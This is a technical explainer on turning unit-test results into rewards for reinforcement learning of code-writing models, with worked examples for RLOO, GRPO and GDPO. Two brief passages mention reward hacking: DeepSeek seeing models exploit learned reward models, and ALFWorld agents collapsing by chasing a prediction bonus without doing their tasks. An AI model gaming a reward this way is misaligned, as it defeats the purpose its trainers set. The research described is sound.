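# Per-test rewards and pass rates in reinforcement learning for code-generating language models

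## What rewards can a set of unit tests give a model?

A language model writes a program one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, picking each token at random according to probabilities that depend on the text so far. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a computer scores them, and a training algorithm makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely and those of the worse attempts less likely. In programming, the scores mostly come from unit tests. A unit test is one input together with the output that a correct program should give for it. Running the program on that input shows whether it passes, so scoring doesn't require a human reader or a second neural network that estimates quality.

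One test is rarely enough, since a program can handle one input and fail on another, so problems come with test suites, which vary widely in size. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, built a collection of 87,149 problems averaging about 16 tests each. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) introduced suites of about 200 tests, while *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran at most five per problem to train a model in the programming language Q. Many tests are machine-generated. Contest websites do not publish their full suites, so the Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), had an earlier model write programs that generate tests. DeepSeek then discarded tests that gave wrong results on known-correct submissions and kept sets of tests that exposed known-incorrect ones.

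Running a program on its unit tests produces a list of passes and fails. The usual training algorithms need a single number for each program, so the trainer has to decide how to convert the list into one.

### One problem, four programs, five tests

In an invented problem, a program is given a list of integers and must return the largest product of two entries. The five tests use a short list of positive numbers, a list whose largest number appears twice, a list in which two negative numbers give the answer, a list with just two entries, both positive, and a list of a million numbers in which two negatives again give the answer. Each run has a time limit.

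The model writes four programs for one problem. Such a set of attempts is called a *group*, and the trainer compares the attempts in it with one another. Groups in real training runs are bigger. For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question and used 32 questions per training step.

Program A sorts the list and compares the product of the two largest entries with that of the two smallest. Program B tries every pair, which is correct but far too slow for a million entries. Program C deletes repeats and multiplies the two largest numbers that remain. Program D contains a syntax error and never runs. Write s(i,k) for the result of program i on test k, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

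| Program | Positive | Repeat | Negative | Two entries | Million | Pass rate | All-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

A zero doesn't show why a program failed a test. *RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the verdicts that contest judges give when a program gives a wrong answer, runs out of time or memory, crashes, or fails to compile. B's one zero is a timeout, and D's five zeros all come from a single typing mistake.

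### Three ways to score a row

The trainer can keep a row as it stands. The *per-test rewards* of program i are the separate results s(i,1), s(i,2), …, s(i,K), where K is the number of tests. Averaging them gives the *pass-rate reward*:

pass-rate reward of i = [s(i,1) + s(i,2) + … + s(i,K)] / K

Multiplying them gives the *all-pass reward*, which is 1 for a *full pass* (a program that passes every test) and 0 for anything less:

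all-pass reward of i = s(i,1) × s(i,2) × … × s(i,K)

Each step throws information away. With five tests there are 32 possible rows, six possible pass rates and two possible all-pass rewards.

*Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the pass rate as one case of a weighted sum, w(1)·s(i,1) + … + w(K)·s(i,K), where the *test weight* w(k) is the amount that passing test k adds to the reward. For the pass rate, every weight equals 1/K. No set of fixed weights reproduces the all-pass reward for a suite of two or more tests, because the amount that passing one test adds depends on whether the program passes the others. Fixing the million-entry test adds a full point to program B's all-pass reward but nothing to program C's, because C would still fail two other tests.

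The pass-rate and all-pass rewards are also different training objectives. A model's average all-pass reward on a problem is the probability that it writes a program that passes every test. Its average pass-rate reward is its probability of passing each test, averaged over the tests, whether or not the passes occur in the same program. Suppose half of one model's programs pass every test and the other half pass none, while every program from a second model passes exactly half the tests. Both models average 0.5 on the pass-rate reward, but on the all-pass reward the first averages 0.5 and the second averages 0.

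Papers often use the ambiguous term "binary" for the all-pass reward, which is 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use it this way throughout *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, as do Zeng and colleagues when they write that they "set the pass rate to be a binary reward". But each test result is also binary, so the term could describe keeping the results separate, which is nearly the opposite of combining them into one all-pass reward. Readers cannot tell which is meant without a formula, and the term "all-pass reward" avoids this ambiguity.

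### From reward to update

Pass rates are never negative, so an algorithm that raised each program's probability in proportion to its reward would raise C's along with A's. It would need a great many samples before the difference between their rewards had a noticeable effect. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline from the reward. The result, called the *advantage*, is how far the program's reward lies above or below the baseline. Its sign determines whether the update raises or lowers the program's probability, and its magnitude determines the size of the update.

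An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a value network, a second network that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that this network is usually about as large as the model itself, so it uses a lot of memory and computation. Two newer methods take the baseline from the group instead.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the mean reward of the *other* programs in the group. For program B:

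- pass-rate reward: 0.8 − (1.0 + 0.4 + 0.0)/3 = +0.33
- all-pass reward: 0 − (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = −0.33

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Again for program B:

- pass-rate reward: (0.8 − 0.55)/0.384 = +0.65
- all-pass reward: (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58

The full set of advantages looks like this:

| Program | RLOO, pass rate | RLOO, all-pass | GRPO, pass rate | GRPO, all-pass |
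|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.60 | +1.00 | +1.17 | +1.73 |
| B | +0.33 | −0.33 | +0.65 | −0.58 |
| C | −0.20 | −0.33 | −0.39 | −0.58 |
| D | −0.73 | −0.33 | −1.43 | −0.58 |

The pass-rate reward makes the model more likely to write slow programs like B, which try every pair, while the all-pass reward makes it less likely to and scores B no higher than the program that does not run. The table is not enough to tell which reward is better, because that depends on what the model would write next. B could be a correct idea that the model would go on to speed up, or a dead end that passes four easy tests.

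The main difference between RLOO and GRPO is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. An RLOO advantage is just the distance from the group mean multiplied by N/(N − 1), where N is the size of the group (so 4/3 here). GRPO's division removes information about how far apart the rewards are. In a group of two programs with pass rates of 0.50 and 0.52, GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1, the same as it would for pass rates of 0 and 1. RLOO gives −0.02 and +0.02. According to Li and colleagues, GRPO's updates are more stable but may be biased, while RLOO's are correct on average but noisier. Wang and colleagues leave out the division by default because they say it distorts the balance between easy and hard problems.

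With the advantages in hand, the algorithm changes the model's parameters:

new parameters = old parameters + η × Σ A(i) × ∇ log π(program i | problem)

Here A(i) is the advantage of program i, and π(program i | problem) is the probability that the model gives to that program. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction to move the parameters that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest, and η is a small step size. The update makes programs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The full form of GRPO also caps how much a program can contribute once its probability has drifted from its value at sampling time. The cap matters when the trainer takes several steps on one batch of programs. Li and colleagues used each batch once, so the cap has no effect in their experiments.

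Sometimes there is nothing to update. If all programs in a group receive the same reward, each of them equals the baseline and every advantage is zero. Such a group is *silent*. Replace program A by a second program with a syntax error, and RLOO gives:

- all-pass rewards 0, 0, 0, 0: advantages 0, 0, 0, 0
- pass-rate rewards 0.8, 0.4, 0, 0: advantages +0.67, +0.13, −0.40, −0.40

GRPO also provides no learning signal when every program in a group gets the same reward (implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero). Under the all-pass reward, this happens when either none or all of the programs pass every test. Groups with no full pass are common on hard problems. If a model has a 1% chance of writing a full pass, a group of 16 programs contains none 85% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the computation used to generate them. Many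 trainers select their problems beforehand, which reduces the number of such groups. Zeng and colleagues kept the quarter of their problems with lower pass rates and more varied results, and *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* dropped problems that the model nearly always or almost never solved within ten tries.

The usual yardstick for the trained model is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs is a full pass. Evaluators sample n programs for a problem, count the c full passes among them, and compute

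pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. For the group in the table, n = 4 and c = 1:

- pass@1 = 1 − 3/4 = 0.25
- pass@2 = 1 − 3/6 = 0.50, since three of the six possible pairs leave out program A

The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, would give 0.44 for pass@2, but Li and colleagues avoid it because it underestimates pass@k on average. Program B earns no credit under pass@k, whatever the value of k. Pass@1 is the average all-pass reward, measured on problems outside the training set. A trainer who uses the all-pass reward is therefore training with the same scoring rule used in the evaluation, while one who uses the pass rate is betting that partial credit will teach the model more effectively.

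### Which tests, and which lines?

Program B raises two separate problems of credit. One is how to weigh the columns of the table against each other, in this case how much the failure on a million entries should count against four passes on short lists. The three rewards, and all the weighted sums between them, are different ways to set those weights.

The other concerns the text of the program. B's error is in its double loop, but the update formula multiplies the log-probability of the whole program by one advantage, so the lines that read the input correctly become more or less likely together with the loop. Keeping test results separate does not help, because a failed test shows that something in the program is wrong but not which line. Methods that try to locate the faulty line need something more, such as error messages that name a line or a second network that assigns credit token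 by token. These methods can be combined with any of the rewards above.

### From CodeRL to the recipes of 2026

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave a program −1.0 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed any test, and +1.0 if it passed every test. A program that failed one test out of fifty therefore got the same reward as one that failed all fifty. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) kept levels of this kind and added a reward for the share of tests passed, −0.3 + 1.3 × pass rate, along with penalties aimed at the faulty line. The constants make the new reward run from CodeRL's −0.3 to its +1.0. Subtracting a baseline removes the −0.3, and the 1.3 only changes the scale, so in substance this is the pass-rate reward. Because it is added to the older levels, a program that gives the right answer on four tests out of five gets 0.44 in total, and one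 that passes every test gets 2.0. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) called the 0-or-1 verdict of a limited test suite noisy, trained a reward model on such verdicts, and used the model's scores instead. On DeepSeek's in-house LeetCode problems, this clearly beat the raw verdicts.

Within a year the company had gone back to running programs against tests for *DeepSeek-R1*. It kept learned reward models away from reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. The R1 paper gives a 1-or-0 reward for mathematics and describes the programming task as passing a full set of hidden tests, but its section on reward design gives no formula for a program that passes only some of them. The natural reading is an all-pass rule, which is how R1 is usually described, and Zeng and colleagues likened their own all-pass reward to it. Partial credit returned in the same year. According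 to Li and colleagues, PRIME used the pass rate as its reward for code, CURE used pass rates to train one model to write both programs and tests, DELTA started with the pass rate and later switched to all-pass, and MiMo gave tests different weights according to difficulty.

Both approaches are in use in 2026. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, gives a reward of 1 if all selected tests pass and 0 otherwise. *MAS-OPD* (2026), which trains several models to work as a team, uses the pass rate as the team's reward. Other rewards fall between these two. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* uses the pass rate plus a bonus of 2.0 if all tests pass. Fu and colleagues square the share of tests that a program passes before its first failure, so a program that fails early gets very little reward.

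Partial-credit rewards can differ widely, as this example with five tests shows. The last column gives the increase in reward from four passes to five, as a share of the total increase from zero passes to five. This share is what matters under GRPO, which removes the absolute scale of the rewards.

| Recipe | None passed | Four of five | All five | Last step's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CodeRL* (program runs) | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 100% |
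| *RLTF*, pass-share reward alone | −0.3 | 0.74 | 1.0 | 20% |
| *Rufus-Air* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| *MAS-OPD*, team reward | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 20% |
| *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* | 0 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 73% |

By this measure, the recipe with a bonus is closer to the all-pass reward than to the plain pass rate. It still differs from the all-pass reward when no program in the group passes every test. In that case the rewards differ only by the small gaps between partial passes, and GRPO scales these gaps up to full size when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

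The technical reports of two large Chinese models from 2026 do not fully specify how test results become rewards. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a stage of training on mathematics, science, code and tool use with GRPO, groups of 32 and "binary outcome rewards". For a program with several tests, that most likely means all-pass, but the report does not define it. In a later stage, GLM-5 learned to repair real software repositories, with tests that a correct fix should turn from fail to pass and tests that it must not break. The sections on that stage explain how the team obtained the tests but give no rule for combining them into a reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives less detail. DeepSeek trained specialist models with GRPO and then merged their skills into one model. The report notes that test cases work well for tasks that are easy to check, but does not state what reward a program gets for passing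 only some of its tests. The strong coding results of these two models are therefore poor evidence for either reward.

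## When do separate per-test rewards differ from their average?

Under the usual update rule, a model often learns exactly the same thing from separate per-test rewards as from their average. Suppose the trainer treats each test as its own reward, subtracts the group's mean on that test, and sums the differences for each program. The sum is the program's pass-rate advantage times the number of tests.

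### Why the sum gives back the pass rate

Write m(k) for the share of the group that passes test k, r(i) for the pass rate of program i, and r̄ for the group's mean pass rate. Then, adding over all K tests:

Σ [s(i,k) − m(k)] = K·r(i) − K·r̄ = K × [r(i) − r̄]

The first step holds because a program's passes add up to K times its pass rate, and the shares m(k) add up to K times the group's mean pass rate.

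For example, Program B from earlier, the slow one that tries every pair, passes four tests, which 3/4, 2/4, 2/4 and 3/4 of the group pass, and fails the million-entry test, which 1/4 pass. Its differences from the group's pass rates are +0.25, +0.50, +0.50, +0.25 and −0.25. They add up to 1.25, which is five times the 0.25 difference between its overall pass rate of 0.80 and the group mean of 0.55.

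RLOO multiplies all these differences by the same N/(N − 1), so splitting the reward makes the update K times as large without changing its direction. A smaller step size would undo this. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the totals, which is also K times as large, so the factor of K cancels and the update stays the same. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives the same identity for any sum of rewards.

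Computing five separate updates, one per test, and applying them together doesn't help either. Each update multiplies an advantage for program i by the same ∇ log π(program i | problem), so the five advantages add up. A small exception occurs when the trainer takes several steps on one batch and applies GRPO's cap to each test's term separately. Once a program's probability has risen far enough, the cap blocks the terms for the tests it passed but not those for the tests it failed. The total then differs from that of a single combined update, but this is a side effect of the cap and adds no new information about the program.

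The argument also holds when tests have unequal weights. In the weighted sum that Wang and colleagues use, subtracting each test's mean before adding the scores gives the same result as subtracting the means afterwards. So any scheme that scores each test on its own, adds the scores and gives the whole program one advantage is equivalent to using a weighted pass rate. For example, giving +1 for a pass and −2 for a failure is equivalent to giving the test a weight of 3, because every program either passes or fails and the two scores differ by 3.

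A trainer can get a really different update by weighting the tests unequally or by combining them with a rule other than a sum, such as the all-pass reward. The trainer can also give different parts of the output different advantages, for instance by applying a failed test's penalty only to the lines that caused the failure. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives different credit to successive stages of one attempt at repairing a repository.

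However, a trainer can compute the all-pass reward from the average alone. Keeping the results separate is useful only if it matters *which* tests a program passed.

### How GRPO's division enlarges small differences

The division that cancels the factor K also removes the size of the gap between rewards, as with the earlier pass rates of 0.50 and 0.52. A single program can gain much more from this in a larger group. Suppose a group of 16 programs is run on 100 tests. If fifteen programs pass 50 tests and one passes 51, the best program gets the same advantage as if the other fifteen had passed none and it had passed all 100.

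| Group | RLOO advantage of the best program | GRPO advantage of the best program |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen pass 50 tests, one passes 51 | +0.01 | +3.87 |
| Fifteen pass none, one passes all 100 | +1.00 | +3.87 |

Under GRPO, one extra test in a hundred earns as large an advantage as the group's only full pass.

This can't happen with the all-pass reward, because its smallest possible gap is 1. In a group of 16 with both passing and failing programs, the standard deviation of 0-or-1 rewards lies between 0.24, when one program differs from the rest, and 0.50, when the group splits evenly. Dividing by it therefore changes the relative size of updates by a factor of about two at most. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved a general version in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, while training models to recommend films, books and music. Their reward could be the share of people answering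 a request who had named a given title. For groups of eight, they showed that GRPO's scaling stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant when rewards are 0 or 1, but can enlarge one person's contribution n-fold when rewards come in steps of 1/n. The same reasoning applies to pass rates, which come in steps of 1/K.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* describes this as a worst case, and the experimental results are consistent with that. Training one model on the averaged reward went badly wrong after about 850 steps. Another model, whose output length was controlled, did about as well with the averaged reward as with a 0-or-1 reward.

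How much dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages depends partly on how much the tests agree. As Hu and colleagues point out for GRPO, the variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Suppose half the programs in a group pass each of ten tests. If the same programs pass all ten, the number of passes has a standard deviation of 5. If the tests' results are unrelated, it is about 1.6. GRPO scales the advantages to the same size in both cases, while RLOO gives larger advantages in the first case.

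A small bonus for partial success doesn't stay small under GRPO. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and added a small reward for predicting what the agent would observe next. Many groups contained no successful attempt, so the bonus supplied most of the difference between their rewards. Multiplying a bonus x by a coefficient λ multiplies its standard deviation by λ too:

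(λx − λx̄) / (λσ) = (x − x̄) / σ

The division cancels the bonus's coefficient. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and with each one the agents ended up completing at most 1% of their tasks. Removing only the division brought them back to the level of agents trained without the bonus.

The same algebra applies to a code reward of "all-pass plus 0.01 times the pass rate". In a group with no full pass, GRPO gives exactly the same advantages as it would for the plain pass rate, apart from the effect of the tiny constant in its denominator. The collapse may not happen with code, because passing tests is at least part of writing a correct program, whereas an agent can make its surroundings predictable without doing any of its task.

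Whether enlarging small differences does harm depends on what those differences mean. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a reward as true quality plus noise. In its experiments, removing the division improved results when a learned reward model gave closely spaced, noisy scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and exact. Pass rates fall between these cases. They are fairly exact, since running a program twice usually gives the same rate, but passing 51 tests instead of 50 may be very little evidence that a program is closer to being correct. The enlargement may also have a benefit. Li and colleagues, who compared pass-rate and all-pass rewards, suggest it as a reason the pass rate sped up early training more under GRPO than under RLOO.

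### Standardizing each test before adding

*GDPO* (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization; Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) moved the division to an earlier step. A team at Nvidia designed the method for training with several rewards at once, such as correctness and length. Their motivating example was a group of two answers, each scored on two 0-or-1 rewards. GRPO gives the answers the same advantages whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although the better answer satisfies one goal in the first case and both in the second.

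GDPO standardizes each reward within the group by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then adds the standardized rewards and rescales the totals across all the problems in the batch. In the example, the better answer's advantage before rescaling is twice as large when it satisfies both goals as when it satisfies only one.

Nothing stops a trainer from treating each unit test as one of the rewards. For 0-or-1 results the standard deviation of test k has a simple form, and the advantage before rescaling is

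A(i) = Σ [s(i,k) − m(k)] / σ(k), where σ(k) = √( m(k) × [1 − m(k)] )

The sum leaves out tests that every program passes or every program fails, since they cannot distinguish between programs. For the rest, σ(k) is the same for every program in the group, so dividing by it amounts to giving test k a weight of 1/σ(k). GDPO applied to single tests is therefore one more reweighted pass rate. In a group of 16, the weights are:

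| Programs that pass the test | σ(k) | Test weight 1/σ(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 4 or 12 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| 2 or 14 | 0.33 | 3.02 |
| 1 or 15 | 0.24 | 4.13 |

A test's weight depends only on how unevenly the group splits between passing and failing it. A test that only one program passes counts as much as a test that only one program fails, so the weighting doesn't favor hard tests over easy ones. The weights can still change how programs rank. A program that passes only one test, which no other program passes, receives 4.13, while a program that passes two tests, each passed by half the group, receives 4.00.

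According to Bay and Yearick (2026) in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, training over many large groups with a 0-or-1 reward raises the success probability p itself when the rewards aren't divided by their standard deviation, and raises 2 arcsin √p when they are. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives the same function up to a constant. Its slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so a small gain in p counts most when p is near 0 or 1. Standardizing each test's rewards separately replaces the sum of the tests' pass probabilities with the sum of 2 arcsin √p over the tests.

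The difference appears in a new group of four programs, A to D, run on five tests. A and B pass tests 1, 2 and 3, C passes tests 1, 2 and 5, and D passes only test 1.

| Program | Results | All-pass advantage | Pass rate minus group mean | GRPO on the pass rate | Standardized test by test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.58 | +1.00 |
| B | 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.58 | +1.00 |
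| C | 1 1 0 0 1 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.58 | +1.31 |
| D | 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −1.73 | −3.31 |

No answer passes every test, so the all-pass reward gives this group no training signal. The pass rate separates D from the others but gives A and C the same reward, since each passes three tests. In *BalCapRL*, a paper on image captions, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) proved the general result that answers with the same total reward get the same advantage if the trainer adds the rewards before normalizing them.

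In the last column, the first test contributes nothing because every program passes it, and the fourth contributes nothing because every program fails it. A pass is worth +0.58 on the second test, +1.00 on the third and +1.73 on the fifth, and a failure is worth −1.73, −1.00 and −0.58 respectively. A therefore gets 0.58 + 1.00 − 0.58 = 1.00, and C gets 0.58 − 1.00 + 1.73 = 1.31. Both programs pass three tests, but C scores higher because it passes the fifth, which no other program passes.

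This may be justified if the fifth test checks the hardest part of the problem, but C may also have produced the right output by luck. The change is also modest. Scaling the last column to a standard deviation of 1, as GRPO would, gives 0.52, 0.52, 0.68 and −1.73, which is close to GRPO's own figures.

Standardizing by test can also give a signal where the pass rate gives none. Suppose four programs each pass one of three tests, with results 100, 100, 010 and 001. Their pass rates are equal, so using the pass rate gives every program an advantage of zero, but standardizing each test separately gives advantages of −0.15, −0.15, +0.15 and +0.15. Liu and colleagues illustrate this effect with three answers and two rewards, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), but their example doesn't work because the second reward is 1 minus the first, so the standardized values cancel and every advantage is still zero.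 With 0-or-1 rewards, the effect requires at least three rewards.

### What happened when trainers used GDPO

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. In the first, small Qwen2.5 models learned to call external software tools, with one reward for the correct format and another for the correct calls. Averaged over five runs, the results on a public test of tool calling were:

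| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion parameters, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Removing the division, which had rescued Wang's agents, here produced a model that never learned the format. Neither choice is safe in every setting.

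In the mathematics experiments, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29.4% on AIME competition problems after training with GDPO and 23.1% after training with GRPO. With GDPO, 6.5% of its answers exceeded the length limit, compared with 10.8% with GRPO. Before this training, the model had scored 29.8% with 91.5% of its answers over the limit, so GDPO made the answers much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy.

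The programming runs used a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters and 24,000 problems. One version had two rewards, the pass rate and a length reward that went only to programs passing every test. Another added a third reward for code that ran without errors. The figures are the average percentage of tests passed:

| Problem set | GRPO, two rewards | GDPO, two rewards | GRPO, three rewards | GDPO, three rewards |
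|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 67.2 | 68.3 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| CodeContests | 63.2 | 65.8 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| Codeforces | 68.1 | 71.2 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| TACO | 45.1 | 48.4 | 44.4 | 45.1 |

With two rewards, GDPO gained 1.1 to 3.3 points. With three, pass rates were nearly equal, though GDPO's programs failed to compile or crashed somewhat less often (18.8% against 20.3% on APPS).

These runs provide little evidence about rewarding each test separately. Liu and colleagues averaged the tests into a pass rate before GDPO standardized anything, so no test had its own weight. They also evaluated the models by the share of tests passed, which can rise even if no more programs pass every test. The length reward required a program to pass every test, so both versions already combined the pass rate with a kind of all-pass reward.

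Hu and colleagues provide a more independent comparison, since they were testing a third method of their own and had no stake in the order of the other two. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with seven rewards, of which the all-pass reward had the largest weight. Pass@1, averaged over four sets of problems, was:

| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
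| 1.5 billion | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| 3 billion | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| 7 billion | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% |

Only the largest model shows a noticeable gap. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practitioners' run logs, none of the four GDPO variants beat a baseline that kept correctness dominant. The collection attributes this to secondary rewards diluting the correctness signal. One of the four variants ran out of memory and another crashed or was unstable, so the logs are weak evidence against GDPO itself.

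Dilution is a real possibility all the same, and Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, calculated when it can occur. They trained models to fix bugs, with a weight of 1 − λ on passing the tests and λ on a second reward for precise edits. After standardizing, a pass is worth at least 2 more than a failure, because the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is never above 0.5. In a group of N programs, the second reward can differ by as much as √(2N) between two of them. A passing program is sure to outrank a failing one only if

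λ < 2 / (2 + √(2N))

For their groups of six, the limit is 0.37, and they set λ to one third. Their 4-billion-parameter model passed about as often as one trained on tests alone (55.3% versus 55.1%) but edited 3.0 lines per task instead of 13.8.

Splitting a suite into single tests avoids the worst version of this problem, in which a partial pass outranks a full pass, because all the weights 1/σ(k) are positive. The weights can still change the order of the partial passes.

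### Passing each test and passing all of them

Of the two objectives, only the all-pass reward depends on whether the passes occur in the same program, and this is true however the tests are weighted. The two objectives can therefore rank two models in opposite orders.

Two hypothetical models write programs for a problem with ten tests. Half of the first model's programs pass all ten, and the other half pass none. Every program from the second model passes the first nine tests and fails the tenth.

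| | Average pass-rate reward | Average all-pass reward | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tests, half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 99.9% |
| Nine tests, every time | 0.9 | 0 | 0% |

The first model is better for a user who needs a working program, since ten attempts will almost certainly include a correct one, but the second has a much higher pass rate.

This preference affects training when one model writes both kinds of program. Say the model takes the first approach with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. Its average pass-rate reward, 0.5q + 0.9(1 − q), rises as q falls, while its average all-pass reward, 0.5q, rises with q. On average, then, training on the pass rate makes the model use the first approach less, even though it is the only one that ever passes every test, while training on the all-pass reward makes the model use it more.

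Standardizing each test doesn't change this outcome. The model passes each of the first nine tests with probability 1 − q/2 and the tenth with probability q/2, so all ten tests have the same standard deviation. Standardizing therefore gives them equal weight, and in large groups the result is again the ordinary pass rate.

The all-pass reward also weights tests implicitly, but each test's weight depends on the other tests. If results on different tests were independent, the chance of passing all of them would be the product of their separate pass rates. A small improvement on one test would then raise that chance in proportion to the product of the other tests' pass rates. For example, if the model passes one test 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the all-pass reward gives the easy test a weight of 0.1 and the hard one a weight of 0.9. The pass rate weights them equally, as does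 per-test standardizing, because both tests have a standard deviation of 0.3. Real test results are rarely independent, so the exact ratio will differ, but the all-pass reward will still give the most weight to a test that fails most of the programs that pass everything else.

A model that always passes every test gets the maximum from both objectives. Below that maximum, the average pass rate only loosely limits the share of programs that pass every test. If the average over K tests is r, that share is at most r and at least 1 − K(1 − r), or zero if that is negative. With ten tests and an average of 0.90, the share can be anywhere from 0% to 90%. With an average of 0.95, it must be at least 50%. With 100 tests, the average must exceed 0.99 to guarantee that any program passes every test.

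## What happens when problems have different numbers of tests?

Splitting a pass rate into per-test rewards multiplies the update by K, the number of tests. A smaller step size can undo this only if every problem has the same K, and real training sets mix suites of very different sizes. Wang and colleagues counted the tests in five public collections of programming problems:

| Collection | Problems | Mean tests | Median tests |
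|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 13,328 | 95.9 | 101 |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,641 | 100.1 | 99 |
| codeforces-cots | 9,556 | 51.1 | 43 |
| TACO | 25,443 | 53.4 | 10 |
| PrimeIntellect | 16,252 | 89.7 | 101 |

In TACO, half the problems have ten tests or fewer, but a minority with very large suites pulls the mean up to 53. Wang and colleagues trained models on 7,436 TACO problems with an average of 104 tests each. The smallest suite had 6 tests and the largest had 1,440, and 804 of the problems had ten or fewer.

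### Adding, averaging and dividing

For the smallest and largest of those suites, adding and averaging work out as follows:

| | 6 tests | 1,440 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sum: gap between a full pass and no passes | 6 | 1,440 |
| Raw sum: value of one test | 1 | 1 |
| Pass rate: gap between a full pass and no passes | 1 | 1 |
| Pass rate: value of one test | 0.17 | 0.0007 |

If the trainer adds up the raw test results, the problem with the most tests has 240 times the reward range of the one with the fewest, and under RLOO its updates can be 240 times as large. Suppose a batch has 32 problems, as in Wang and colleagues' runs, and 31 of them have 104 tests each while one has 1,440. That one problem accounts for 31% of the batch's total reward range, compared with an equal share of 3%, even though it may be no harder or more instructive than the others.

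Averaging gives every problem the same reward range, but a single test counts for 1/6 of the reward on a problem with six tests and 1/1,440 on a problem with 1,440. This does no harm if the larger suite just checks each behavior more often. If 240 of the 1,440 tests involve negative numbers, a program that fails only those tests loses 1/6 of the reward, the same as if it failed one test out of six. But if only one of the 1,440 tests involves negative numbers, a program that fails only that test gets 0.9993, almost the reward for a full pass.

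Under GRPO the factor of K cancels, so the number of tests no longer affects the overall scale of the update. However, GRPO divides all the rewards in a group by the same number, so it can't change how much one test counts relative to another. For example, fifty tests of the same behavior still count fifty times as much as one test of a different behavior.

### Copies of a test

The earlier example, in which programs look for the largest product of two entries in a list, shows how much this matters. Program A is correct, B is too slow for a million entries, and D has a syntax error. Add a program E that always multiplies the two smallest entries. E is right when two negative numbers give the answer or when the list has only two entries, so it passes the negative, two-entry and million-entry tests and fails the other two. Now add fifty copies of one test to the suite:

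| Program | Pass rate, original five tests | With 50 copies of the million-entry test | With 50 copies of the two-entry test | All-pass, all three suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

B, which is correct but slow, starts ahead of E, which uses a wrong method. With fifty copies of the million-entry test, E moves ahead of B. GRPO doesn't prevent this, as B's advantage falls from +0.53 to −0.92 while E's rises from 0 to +0.96. Standardizing each test separately doesn't help either, because each copy still gets its own weight.

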